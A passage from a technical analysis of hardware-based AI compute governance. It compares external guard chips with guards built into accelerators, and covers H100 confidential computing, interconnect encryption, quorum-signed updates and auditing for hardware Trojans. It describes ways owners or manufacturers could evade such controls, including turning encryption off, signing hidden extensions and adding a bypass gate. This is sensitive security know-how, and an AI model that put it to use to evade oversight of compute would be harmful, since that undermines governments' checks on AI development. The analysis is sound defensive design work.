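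Performance is also uncertain. Dhar and colleagues measured slowdowns of about 1.5–5%, but their workloads moved little data compared with AI training. One controller circuit handles 12.96 gigabytes per second, so matching the H100's NVLink rate would take about 70. Each occupies 0.46 square millimetres in an old manufacturing process, so 70 would occupy about 32 square millimetres, excluding the wiring between them. The experiments measured speed but did not test the container against an attacker.

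### Trusting a chip with one rule or with many

Step 4 treats trust as all or nothing, when the amount a chip has to get right varies enormously.

The accelerator can test for plaintext and refuse it without understanding the data, and the test is the same for a training run and a weather simulation. The test should never need to change, so a designer could build it into the link circuits without involving firmware.

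Judging workloads is a much larger task. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to do it:

- The system keeps detailed logs for human auditors.
- Software tries to classify jobs by examining their code and behaviour.
- Developers declare what they are going to compute, and the system checks the declaration.
- The hardware accepts work only through a restricted set of programming tools.

The automated methods need a general-purpose processor, access to the accelerator's data and a lot of software. They can also stop legitimate work by mistake, or miss a forbidden job that its owner has kept rearranging until it passes. A limit on the total computation behind one model requires records from every chip that contributed, and the people who set the limit may have to revise it as training methods change. An accelerator that reliably refuses plaintext could still be unfit for these tasks.

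The critic can fairly reply that not every rule is like that. The examples in step 4 are a limit on cluster size and a licence check. To check a licence, a chip verifies a signature and compares a date. To limit cluster size, it needs a list of approved devices and the agreement among members that Petrie and colleagues propose. Neither is much harder than refusing plaintext. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update may be able to add a licence requirement to existing accelerators, and they cite a report that each Nvidia GPU already contains between 10 and 40 small processor cores. If a government wants to enforce only simple rules like these, step 4 succeeds.

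An owner who can run their own firmware on the accelerator can turn off plaintext refusal, and then the guard's rules don't matter, however good they are. Putting the complicated rules on another chip therefore doesn't reduce the need to trust the accelerator's four functions, but it does avoid adding to them. For example, a flaw in a workload classifier on the guard would not give an attacker the accelerator's private key, but the same flaw might if the classifier shared a processor with the link controls. A well-isolated block on the accelerator die might provide the same protection.

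### Confidential computing on the H100

Confidential computing is the closest commercial equivalent to these functions. It keeps a customer's data and programs secret from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia introduced it for accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the host CPU, and the accelerator keeps the customer's data in a protected region of its own memory. Data sent between the two over PCIe is encrypted.

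Nvidia has published only overviews of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents. They found four kinds of engine on the chip that share the work:

| Engine | Main tasks | Link keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Checks Nvidia's signature on the accelerator's control firmware before that firmware starts | 0 |
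| GPU System Processor | Runs the control firmware and agrees a master secret with the driver on the host CPU | 6 |
| SEC2 (Secure Processor) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data and erases memory; probably also sets up the protected region and signs attestation reports | 6 |
| Copy engines (eight logical units) | Move data, encrypting it as it leaves the protected region and decrypting it as it enters | 32 |

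All 44 keys derive from the one master secret and protect traffic between the host CPU and the accelerator. Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction at each of two software privilege levels. In principle, a guard that took the driver's place in agreeing the master secret with the accelerator could control all 44.

The H100's copy engines come close to refusing to send plaintext over the host link. They encrypt whatever moves from protected to unprotected memory. Once one of the chip's computing units has used the protected region, the hardware blocks that unit from any other memory. The H100 also accepts only signed firmware and has a unique identity key that Nvidia burns into it during manufacture. These features support the critic's view that an accelerator can enforce a rule against the person who controls its host computer.

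Gu and colleagues also measured how much a host can read from the chip's control registers, which store settings and status and which a host normally uses to manage an accelerator. They read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the fields had visible contents. With it on, only 0.02% did, and 99.78% returned zero. Fields that the chip doesn't use can also return zero, so the results don't show exactly how many registers the chip's firewall hides. The firewall left 1,042 fields readable, and Nvidia has not published a full account of what they do.

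Nvidia has released the source code of its kernel drivers and some attestation tools, but not the firmware for the security engines or the parts of CUDA, its programming platform, that launch programs and move data. Gu and colleagues therefore listed the security of the CUDA data path as unknown. They also could not determine which engine handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk attributed it to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents attributed it to SEC2.

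Researchers found weaknesses in several of the paths they could examine. The channel that carries commands to the GPU System Processor encrypted the commands' contents but not most of the accompanying information. An attacker on the host could change the markers for the start and end of the queue, and so reorder, repeat or drop commands. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task were also unprotected.

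None of these flaws lets anyone switch the encryption off, so they are not evidence that plaintext refusal would fail. But they complicate the distinction between one simple rule and many difficult ones, because even "encrypt everything that leaves" required four kinds of engine and dozens of keys on the H100, and Nvidia still left parts of some paths exposed. Gu and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, since Nvidia had to add protection separately to older software that moved data in many different ways. The control firmware also comes with the driver, so it can change with each release. A refusal built into the link circuits would be simpler to trust than one spread across these engines, keys and firmware.

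### Which products encrypt the links between accelerators

None of the H100's 44 keys protects NVLink traffic. For customers who use several accelerators together, Nvidia offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight accelerators in a server and the four switches that connect them. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the accelerators but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Nvidia said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

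A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* accepted that a physical attacker could get at the NVLink data, but said the attacker would have trouble finding equipment to decode Nvidia's proprietary signals and would probably have to modify the circuit board. This offers some reassurance to a customer who fears eavesdropping. It is less relevant to governance, because an owner who wants to join two groups of accelerators only needs to connect hardware that already uses NVLink and doesn't have to decode anything.

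Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators. Software support came later. Nvidia (2025) listed only single-accelerator confidential modes for Blackwell in release notes from the same month, August 2025. A customer later reported on the forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that full NVLink encryption was working on servers with eight B200s. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) now lists it as a feature of the eight-accelerator B200 and B300 systems. An NVL72 rack is much larger, with 72 accelerators sharing a network.

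Nvidia says the confidential computing in Vera Rubin, which it announced in January 2026, extends "across the full rack-scale platform". According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, this protection includes the entire NVLink network, with encryption on every connection. VentureBeat reports that it covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

UALink is an open standard that competes with NVLink. Its first full version, from April 2025, can connect up to 1,024 accelerators and includes a security layer called UALinkSec. *Securing UALink*, by Neustadter and van der Leest, describes this layer and the module that their company, Synopsys, sells to implement it. UALinkSec uses AES-GCM and requires encryption, but authentication is optional.

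Authentication is optional in UALinkSec, which is a serious gap for governance. Without authentication tags, UALinkSec would still stop an eavesdropper from reading the data, but an owner could insert data from an unapproved accelerator.

The source of the keys matters too. In Synopsys's design, a security module on the chip derives the keys and loads them into the encryption engine, so an external guard would have to send its keys through that module or replace it. Neustadter and van der Leest also mention a failsafe that derives keys as needed, so that data stays protected when nobody has loaded any. This is sensible for privacy, but a governed accelerator would have to keep the link shut until its guard supplied a key.

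### Who can turn the encryption off

In these products the owner generally chooses whether to encrypt. Nvidia defines three confidential-computing modes for the H100, and describes the one with all protections off as "Standard NVIDIA H100 operation". The setting can be stored in a memory chip attached to the accelerator, according to Gu and colleagues, and a change takes effect at the next reset. The software described in Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* turns confidential computing on by default, but an administrator can override the default for a whole cluster or any single machine.

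UALinkSec is also optional. The UALink white paper, quoted in GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification*, describes what the layer provides "when enabled". Nothing in Nvidia's description of Vera Rubin suggests that its customers will lose the choice.

Owners have a commercial reason to leave encryption off. In Nvidia's own tests on a B300 system, turning on confidential computing reduced a large language model's throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

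Attestation does not solve this. A guard could require proof that the confidential mode is on before releasing any keys, but an accelerator with the mode off doesn't need keys. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about protected software environments, which make it harder to falsify the record of a job but don't stop the owner from running something else. Optional encryption can help an owner prove something about a particular job, but it doesn't restrain an owner who is unwilling to cooperate.

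The manufacturer would have to remove the "off" setting so that encryption is permanent, and also make the accelerator take its keys from the paired guard instead of the owner's driver. Confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of the machine, and the customer's own software negotiates the keys. Under a governance rule, the customer may be the person the rule is meant to restrain.

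Blackwell already has much of the necessary circuitry. But only the accelerator's manufacturer can make these changes, because they involve its closed firmware and possibly the silicon. A third party could in principle add a sealed enclosure and an inline guard to an accelerator it didn't make, but it could not make the accelerator refuse plaintext.

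## Changing the rules after the chips are deployed

According to step 5 of the redundancy argument, an external guard's one technical advantage is that its rules can change while the accelerator stays the same. Accelerators remain in service for years, during which training methods, agreements between governments and known attacks may all change. But updates can involve new rules or firmware, new cryptographic algorithms, or new guard hardware. Putting the guard on a separate chip does little to make its rules easier to change, though it helps more when the guard hardware itself has to be replaced.

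### How a guard checks an update

Secure boot already lets ordinary devices reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, adds a version number that must be higher than a value in the device's protected memory. Without this number, an owner could reinstall any past release, including one with more lenient rules, because its signature remains valid.

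When several parties share control of a guard, Petrie and Aarne replace the manufacturer's signature with signatures from k of n named parties. Their sample code first computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then checks the signatures one at a time and accepts the firmware once k different parties have validly signed that hash.

Suppose five governments, A to E, each hold one key, and the guard requires three signatures. Version 8 of the firmware arrives with six signatures attached:

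| Signature | Result | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| A, on version 8 | Valid | 1 |
| A again | Skipped, because A already counts | 1 |
| F, on version 8 | Skipped, because F is not on the list | 1 |
| B, on version 7 | Fails, because the hash is different | 1 |
| C, on version 8 | Valid | 2 |
| D, on version 8 | Valid, and the guard accepts the update | 3 |

The guard installs version 8 although B and E have not signed it. A thief would have to steal three governments' keys to install false rules, and updates can continue if two governments lose theirs. To block an update, a party or alliance needs n − k + 1 votes, which is three here. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which would be two, but the other three votes could still approve the update.

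Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, a state would have to worry that the others might pass, say, a rule that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses. Their basic design therefore requires every member of a small group of states to sign each new rule. This makes abuse harder, but new rules have to wait until the state most willing to accept the risk agrees, and losing a single key would stop all updates.

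### Making owners install the update

An owner who prefers the old rules can ignore a new version. Rollback protection doesn't help, because the owner has never installed anything newer. Petrie and Aarne think this is acceptable if the guard only attests to the rules it applies, since other parties can see which version it is running. To enforce new rules, they would make the accelerator depend on an expiring licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. The guard stops the accelerator if it has gone too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence allows.

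Suppose licences last three months. A guard running version 7 receives a licence on 15 February that allows version 7 or later, and the quorum releases version 8 on 1 March. The owner can work under the old rules until 15 May. The next licence requires version 8, so the owner must then install it or stop. Licences can arrive by any route, including on a storage device carried into the building, so the chips need no internet connection.

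Shorter licences bring new rules into force sooner but create more work for operators. Davidad wants policies to be updatable about every ten minutes so that governments could use them to respond to an AI emergency. The updates could arrive through a data diode, which physically carries data in only one direction and so cannot leak anything out. But if each policy also expired after ten minutes, a longer interruption to the broadcast would stop every chip that relied on it.

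The guard also needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. Petrie and Aarne's alternative is counting the chip's operating cycles, but this measures use instead of time, so an owner could leave chips idle and save up their remaining use under the old rules.

If chips lock down when their guard software expires and all the signers must agree to an update, any one signer can cause everyone's chips to lock down by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that finds a way round its own guards and then withholds updates from everyone else. They would let a smaller group of signers, such as a majority, extend the current version's expiry date.

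That remedy can be abused too. Once every state has agreed to stricter rules, a few could secretly sign an extension of the previous version and use it in some of their data centres. The guards there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, or having chips attest to their version, although a state could claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. They also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guard processor that numbers every signature and does not produce conflicting ones. They leave the details of that system to further research.

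### The same functions on the accelerator die

To do all this, a guard needs a general-purpose processor, storage for the public keys, a version number that can only increase, and a trustworthy clock. A built-in guard can have all four. Commercial accelerators already contain processors that run signed firmware, and the k-of-n check works the same way on any chip.

Storing the version number is tricky because the most advanced manufacturing processes generally don't offer rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. A designer can use microscopic fuses instead and blow one for each new version. Monthly firmware updates for ten years would need 120 fuses. Policy updates every ten minutes would need more than 52,000 a year, but short-lived policies could use expiry dates instead.

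Software updates alone therefore don't justify a separate chip. Keeping the rules apart from the accelerator's other firmware has some practical value. The H100's control firmware can change with each driver release, so if it also contained the rules, governments might have to approve every routine bug fix. But either kind of guard can keep the rules in a separate file with its own signatures.

### Who holds the signing keys

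Who can authorise an update matters more. Accelerator firmware normally needs only the manufacturer's signature. A government with legal power over the manufacturer could order it to sign new rules, and other governments would have no vote. A separate guard can be built to require approval from a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie propose writing the approving states' public keys into the guard during assembly, so the accelerator's manufacturer would not need to hold a signing key.

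A built-in guard could do the same if it were a self-contained block on the die with its own key store. The block would have fixed start-up code, protected memory, and the quorum's public keys. It would run only firmware signed by the quorum, while the rest of the accelerator kept running the manufacturer's. Petrie and Aarne also suggest dedicated blocks for the guard, but their reason is to let outsiders audit the design.

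The manufacturer must not be able to bypass this block. No other processor on the chip should be able to write to the block's memory, and no debugging mode should skip its start-up check. Someone must also confirm that the factory stored the right public keys, because a manufacturer that substituted its own would control the rules completely. If these conditions hold, a built-in guard is as independent of the manufacturer's signing key as an external one.

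An external guard does not fully remove the manufacturer's control either. When the arrangement relies on encryption alone, the accelerator must refuse plaintext. If firmware enforces that refusal, the manufacturer can sign a new version that accepts plaintext, which makes the quorum's control over the guard useless. Designers can prevent this by building the refusal into fixed circuits, or by making the accelerator require the quorum's signatures on any firmware that controls its links. An accelerator that requires those signatures already has a key store and a quorum check, which are much of what a built-in guard would need for the same governments to control it.

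An inline guard in a shared enclosure avoids this problem, because it can block any accelerator firmware that the quorum has not approved.

### Changing the quorum and limiting its power

Davidad wants a quorum to be able to change the quorum. One government or a small group could then start the system and admit others later, without manufacturing new chips. Petrie and Aarne's scheme allows this, because an update can change the list of signers or the number of signatures the guard requires.

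This means that, in the example with five governments, A, C and D could sign an update that removes B and E. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. The higher threshold has to apply to any update that can alter the checking code, whatever its stated purpose. Otherwise, three governments could rewrite the code so that it no longer required anyone else's signature.

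Davidad also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out some future policies, so that governments can credibly promise never to restrict certain things. Such a promise needs firmware that nobody can change. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal set of rules that would always be available to the owner, though the accelerator would run below full speed under them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the permanent rules could allow any computation on a sufficiently small cluster. A generous size limit would take away much of governments' control, while a strict one would make the promise worth little to owners. Nobody could force owners to install a fix for a security flaw in these rules.

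Aarne and Petrie consider an easier kind of promise, a "ratchet" under which rules can only become more permissive. It needs no special code, because owners who are not forced to update can choose to install only the updates that give them more freedom. But governments then cannot tighten the rules when they discover a new danger, so the first version would have to be very restrictive. Petrie and colleagues concluded that general limits on future updates are "most likely not feasible", at least in early devices. Moving the guard to another chip would not make such limits easier to write.

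### Replacing a cryptographic algorithm

The guard and the accelerator use public-key cryptography to authenticate each other and to pass session keys. A large quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key methods. Davidad argues that a guard might need post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such computers, within its lifetime, and so recommends including fast hardware for it. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

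In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not currently threaten the lattice-based standards. Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also wrote that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. However, the result shows that scaling up these systems would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed, and CIRG expects others to improve the attack.

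US agencies issued a separate warning on 2 December after AI companies told them of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, although the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the government has not said which algorithms it means. NIST's statement of 3 December (NIST, 2026) also names no algorithms and gives no technical details, so chip designers cannot yet plan around the discoveries.

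These events support designing chips so that their algorithms can be replaced later, but they give no reason to abandon the current standards. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms in hardware and firmware as well as software, without losing security or interrupting operations.

Suppose an accelerator performs ML-KEM in fixed circuits, and cryptographers later find a practical attack on ML-KEM. Changing the external guard is not enough to fix this, whether the quorum sends it new firmware with a different method or the owner plugs in a newer guard. The accelerator can still perform only ML-KEM, so it cannot take part in the new exchange.

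The accelerator's half of the exchange must therefore be updatable too, or include a second method from the start. After the change, the accelerator has to reject the old, broken method. Otherwise the owner could make both chips fall back to it, much as they could switch an optional encrypted link to plaintext.

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine methods with different mathematical foundations. The guard and the accelerator could carry out two key exchanges, producing K₁ and K₂, and hash the results together to get the key they use:

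K = H(K₁, K₂)

An attacker would then have to break both exchanges to learn K. This protection is especially useful for fixed circuits. Alternatively, the factory could put the same random secret in both chips, which could then derive their shared keys using AES alone. Attacks on public-key cryptography would not affect this link, but the factory would have to protect the secret, and a replacement guard would need a copy.

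The signatures on updates need the same attention. The five governments in the earlier example would probably all sign with the same method. Anyone who broke it could forge every signature, so requiring three signatures would offer no protection. The quorum would have to distribute a replacement before the old method was broken, because guards would use the old method to check the update that introduces the new one. Each government could instead sign every update with two unrelated methods from the beginning.

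Replacing AES-GCM would be harder, because encryption at the speed of NVLink practically requires dedicated circuits on the accelerator, which new firmware cannot change. The lattice results do not apply to AES-GCM, but someone could still find a flaw in the method or in an engine that implements it.

An inline guard in a shared enclosure has an advantage here because it does all the encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest building guards partly from FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The quorum could then update the guard with a new encryption engine, which is not possible for ordinary circuits on an accelerator die.

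Speed limits this advantage. Matching the H100's NVLink rate would take 72 of the AES engines that Heer and colleagues tested, enough to fill between three and four FPGAs. A guard for a network card carrying 100 gigabytes per second would need eight engines, or about 40% of one FPGA.

### Replacing the guard itself

Firmware cannot repair a dead chip or correct every circuit flaw. An owner can replace a faulty external guard and keep the accelerator, but may have to replace both if the guard is built in. If the fault is in the design, correcting it across the industry could take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a built-in guard to all leading accelerators. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Correcting an existing design might take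 less engineering time, but the old chips would still have to go out of use.

Data centres already use replaceable security hardware. One example is the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in part that manages a server and that an operator can replace without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne consider it as a possible guard but warn that it is not on the main data path, so an attacker might more easily give it false readings. This matters less for a key-holding guard, because it does not read the traffic.

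Pairing makes replacement difficult. If the accelerator's stored copy of the guard's public key can never change, the accelerator becomes useless when the guard fails. If the owner can change it freely, they can install a fake guard that approves everything. Someone other than the owner must therefore authorise the change. A workable procedure might have five steps:

1. The new guard generates a private key, and inspectors confirm that the matching public key belongs to a genuine guard.
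2. The quorum signs a statement that names the accelerator, the new public key and a serial number.
3. The accelerator checks the signatures and confirms that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted.
4. The accelerator replaces the stored public key and records the new serial number.
5. The other guards in the data centre remove the old guard's public key from their tables, so that it can no longer join a cluster.

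The serial number acts as rollback protection for hardware. Without it, an owner could keep an old guard with a known flaw and the statement that once authorised it, then later pair that guard with the accelerator again.

A quorum of governments could not easily approve every repair. If 2% of guards failed each year, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators with one guard each would need 320 replacements, or about six a week. Governments would probably appoint a smaller body to sign the statements for these replacements. Anyone who stole that body's key could pair accelerators with fake guards without any government signing new rules, so the key would need as much protection as the keys that control the rules.

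The accelerator could instead accept any guard that has a certificate from an approved manufacturer. Repairs would be quick, but an attacker who extracted the private key from one genuine guard could use it to impersonate a guard to any number of accelerators. This could continue until every accelerator had been updated to reject that key.

The five-step procedure also requires the accelerator to store the quorum's public keys, check several signatures and keep a counter that can only increase. A guard needs the same functions for quorum updates. Making an external guard safely replaceable therefore brings the accelerator closer to having a guard of its own, although the accelerator still doesn't have to run the rules.

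A shared enclosure removes most of the benefit. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open the casing after assembly, and a casing that responds to tampering might destroy the accelerator if someone tried to reach the guard. The owner would then have to replace both chips together, as with a built-in guard. Inspectors might be able to open and reseal a casing that only shows evidence of tampering. Otherwise, the guard is easy to replace mainly in the arrangement that relies on encryption alone, where the accelerator has the most to enforce.

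Replaceable guards also weaken promises that governments intend to be permanent. A quorum could write a limit on its future powers into code that nobody can change, and later refuse to license any guard containing that code. Owners would then have to install new guards without the limit. Permanent code on the accelerator die that allowed some computation without a licence would protect the owner for as long as the accelerator worked.

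## Auditing a separate processor and auditing part of the accelerator

The other advantage of an external guard granted in step 5 is that it can be audited separately. Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guard is easier to audit than an accelerator because it can be smaller, simpler and slower, and contains no trade secrets that would stop its designers from publishing everything. This is true of the guard's own logic, but where encryption has to prevent a bypass, auditors must also examine the accelerator, so a separate guard saves them much less work.

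### What an auditor has to establish

Governments that rely on the rules want to know that the owner cannot escape them. The owner wants to know that the guard won't leak secrets or let a foreign government switch the machines off. To satisfy either, an auditor has to establish three things:

1. The design is sound. Its circuits and firmware do what their designers say, with no backdoor and no serious mistake.
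2. The manufactured chip matches the design.
3. The chip in the data centre is a genuine copy of the one that the auditor examined.

Reviewers can address the first by reading the source code, testing it and sometimes proving properties of it. Official certification helps but has limits. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects keys, despite its high security certification (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

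Auditing part of the accelerator is harder because the company that designs a chip usually pays another company, the foundry, to make it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes how the designers send the foundry a file specifying the shapes of the transistors and wires, which the foundry uses to make masks, the stencils that print the pattern on silicon. Someone at any of these stages could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. A Trojan may do nothing until a particular signal triggers it, and a software update may not be able to remove it.

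Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a Trojan's trigger. If a Trojan turns off a security check when it receives a secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a trillion numbers a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find it. Auditors therefore have to inspect the circuit itself by stripping the chip layer by layer and imaging it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can never inspect the same chip that goes into the data centre.

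The third usually depends on attestation with a secret key inside each chip. Inspection can show where the chip stores the key, but not whether the factory kept a copy. With that copy, an ordinary computer could pass as an audited guard. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* raises this problem and two others. Auditors need a trustworthy blueprint to compare the chip with, and everyone else needs a reason to believe the auditors.

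### Scans of randomly chosen chips

Petrie and Aarne's first method for a separate guard is to publish the design and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The selection has to be random so that the manufacturer cannot supply clean samples. If a fraction f of the chips contains a Trojan and auditors scan n of them, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about:

(1 − f)ⁿ

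Suppose a manufacturer makes 100,000 guards. If 1,000 are bad, scanning 300 gives auditors about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only ten are bad, the same 300 scans will miss all of them 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the auditors would have to scan, and so destroy, about 26,000 guards.

Sampling therefore works well against a Trojan in the masks, which appears in every chip printed from them, but poorly against someone who swaps a few chips. Swapping a few may be enough for an attack, because under the cluster protocol one compromised guard can hold the session keys of every accelerator in its group.

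The calculation also assumes that a scan reveals the Trojan. Some Trojans change only the dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts electricity. The wiring looks the same, so the change is much harder to see.

A separate guard is still better suited to this method than an accelerator. It costs far less to destroy, and its designers can use an older manufacturing process with larger features that are easier to photograph. They could also publish the whole layout, or as much of it as the foundry's confidentiality terms allow.

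### Reconfigurable chips

Petrie and Aarne's second method is to run some or all of the guard's logic on an FPGA. The foundry makes the FPGA as a uniform grid of circuits, which a configuration file later turns into a particular device. Auditors can read the file, and the regular grid may make physical irregularities easier to spot.

The foundry also doesn't know where on the grid the important functions will go. A Trojan that attacks the signature check has to be in the part of the grid that runs the check, and the guard's operators can choose among many configurations that do the same job using different parts. Petrie and Aarne expect this to make many Trojans impractical.

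However, auditors need to know that the FPGA loaded the published configuration. They also have to trust the fixed circuits that load it and the software that produced it from source code.

### Three guards and a vote

The third method uses guards from different manufacturers that all run the same instructions, and the device compares their outputs. With three guards, the device can act on any output that at least two of them produce. If one guard has a backdoor and approves a cluster of 500 accelerators when the limit is 100, the device still rejects the cluster because the other two guards do.

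Suppose each manufacturer has a 10% chance of having supplied a compromised design. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two of the three are compromised is:

3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 2.8%

Making the guards independent is the difficult part. Three companies might buy the same circuit block from one supplier or use the same foundry. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, which different brands may share. The guards also run the same instructions, so a mistake in those instructions makes all three give the same wrong answer.

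Petrie and Aarne warn that using several guards may make sabotage easier, since one compromised guard could disrupt the accelerator. Requiring two of three guards to agree limits this risk if a compromised guard can do nothing but vote. If all three must agree, any one of them can stop the work.

Voting also does nothing to keep secrets. If all three guards know a session key, the one with the backdoor can leak it while voting correctly every time. One solution is for each guard to supply a random part of the key, R₁, R₂ or R₃, over its own private channel to the accelerator, which combines them:

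K = R₁ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ R₃

No guard then has K unless it obtains the other two parts. But any one guard can block the link by withholding its part, so the arrangement improves secrecy at the expense of the protection against sabotage. The accelerator also has to maintain three pairings and combine the parts correctly, so the auditors have more to check inside it.

### TNIC, a small trusted device on the network

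Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025, *TNIC*) built a network card that shows how small the trusted part of an external device can be. The card adds proof of origin and order to each message, to let cloud servers work together even if some of them send false information, for example by sending conflicting messages to different machines.

The trusted circuit, which they call the attestation kernel, sits between the computer's memory and the network. For each message m, it computes a code α from a secret key k that it shares with the receiving card, its own device number ID, and a counter c:

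α = HMAC(k, m ‖ ID ‖ c)

HMAC is a standard way to authenticate data with a secret key, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The receiving card repeats the calculation. It accepts the message only if the codes match and c is the next number in the sequence, so nobody can forge, repeat or reorder messages unnoticed. A guard at the network interface could use the same method to protect its messages to other guards.

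The attestation kernel has 2,114 lines of code. Giantsidi and colleagues compared this with running the whole application in a protected virtual machine, which required trusting about 2.3 million lines, nearly all of them in the operating system. The attestation kernel used 2.6% of the main logic on their FPGA, and the complete card design used 16.6%.

TNIC took 23 microseconds to produce a code, including 16 to move data to and from the card. Two protected environments on ordinary processors took about 45 and 90 microseconds to do the same. But sending messages through TNIC took 3 to 20 times as long as through a similar card without the protection. A 128-byte packet took 16 microseconds instead of 5, and a 32-kilobyte packet took 399 instead of about 20.

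The slowdown is greatest for large packets because HMAC has to process a message in order. AES-GCM can process many blocks at once, so an encrypting guard doesn't have to be this slow. The FPGA can also fit at most 32 copies of the attestation kernel, one per connection, while an accelerator that communicates with every other accelerator in a group of 72 needs 71 connections.

Giantsidi and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove several properties of the design. For example, any message a card accepts must have come from a genuine card in a valid state. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the protocols, so they do not cover mistakes in the 2,114 lines of code that implement the protocols, or Trojans in the chip.

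The card can also prove its identity. The company that supplies the configuration first sends the card a random number. The card replies with a signed statement that identifies its control program and traces back to a key the manufacturer burned into the card. The company sends the configuration and its secrets only after checking this statement.

TNIC therefore provides some evidence that a design is sound and that the deployed card is genuine. It does not show that the chip matches its design, because Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the physical package are trustworthy. A government checking a rival's guards could not make that assumption. The 2,114 lines also contain no rules about AI, so a guard that judges workloads would need a lot more code.

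### An open block inside a closed chip

Someone who prefers a built-in guard can reply that the manufacturer could publish only the design of the dedicated guard block that Petrie and Aarne suggest, and keep the rest of the accelerator's design private.

The chip industry already does something similar with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs and TPUs. Microsoft established the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). Early reporting in SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* suggested that Microsoft and Google would require it in chips supplied to their data centres. Microsoft now describes adoption as broad, though the post does not list products. Storage-device makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop its newer features for managing storage keys, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025),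 the industry group that hosts the project.

The current specification of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is revision 2.1. Caliptra gives a chip a unique identity, records the firmware and settings the chip started with, and signs that record for anyone who asks. A fuller version also controls secure boot and updates for the whole chip. Manufacturers are supposed to use the published circuits and firmware unmodified, so that one review can cover many products.

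The full block contains 1,640,145 logic gates, and Bryankel estimates that 62% of this logic handles cryptography and keys. At about four transistors per gate, the full block, not counting memory, is less than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Outside companies formally verify each release, independent reviewers examine it, and the project publishes its tests and results, which makes it more open than most separate security chips.

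Caliptra shows that competing manufacturers will put a shared, public security block inside chips that are otherwise secret. A guard's own logic could therefore be open to inspection even if it were built into the accelerator instead of a separate chip. However, Caliptra isn't a guard, and its governance would need to change if governments relied on it, because the four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

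### Where the block meets the rest of the die

Everything around the block remains hard to audit. In Caliptra's simpler version, the surrounding chip reports which firmware it is about to run, and Caliptra signs the report. If the closed part of the chip reports the wrong firmware, Caliptra signs a false statement. The specification includes manipulated reports among its threats, but it excludes the physical integration of the block into a chip and attacks that open the package.

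A built-in guard would have the same problem with its commands. Suppose a guard block sends a signal G to the link circuit, where 1 means "this link may run". Someone working for the manufacturer could add a single gate outside the block:

link on = G OR T

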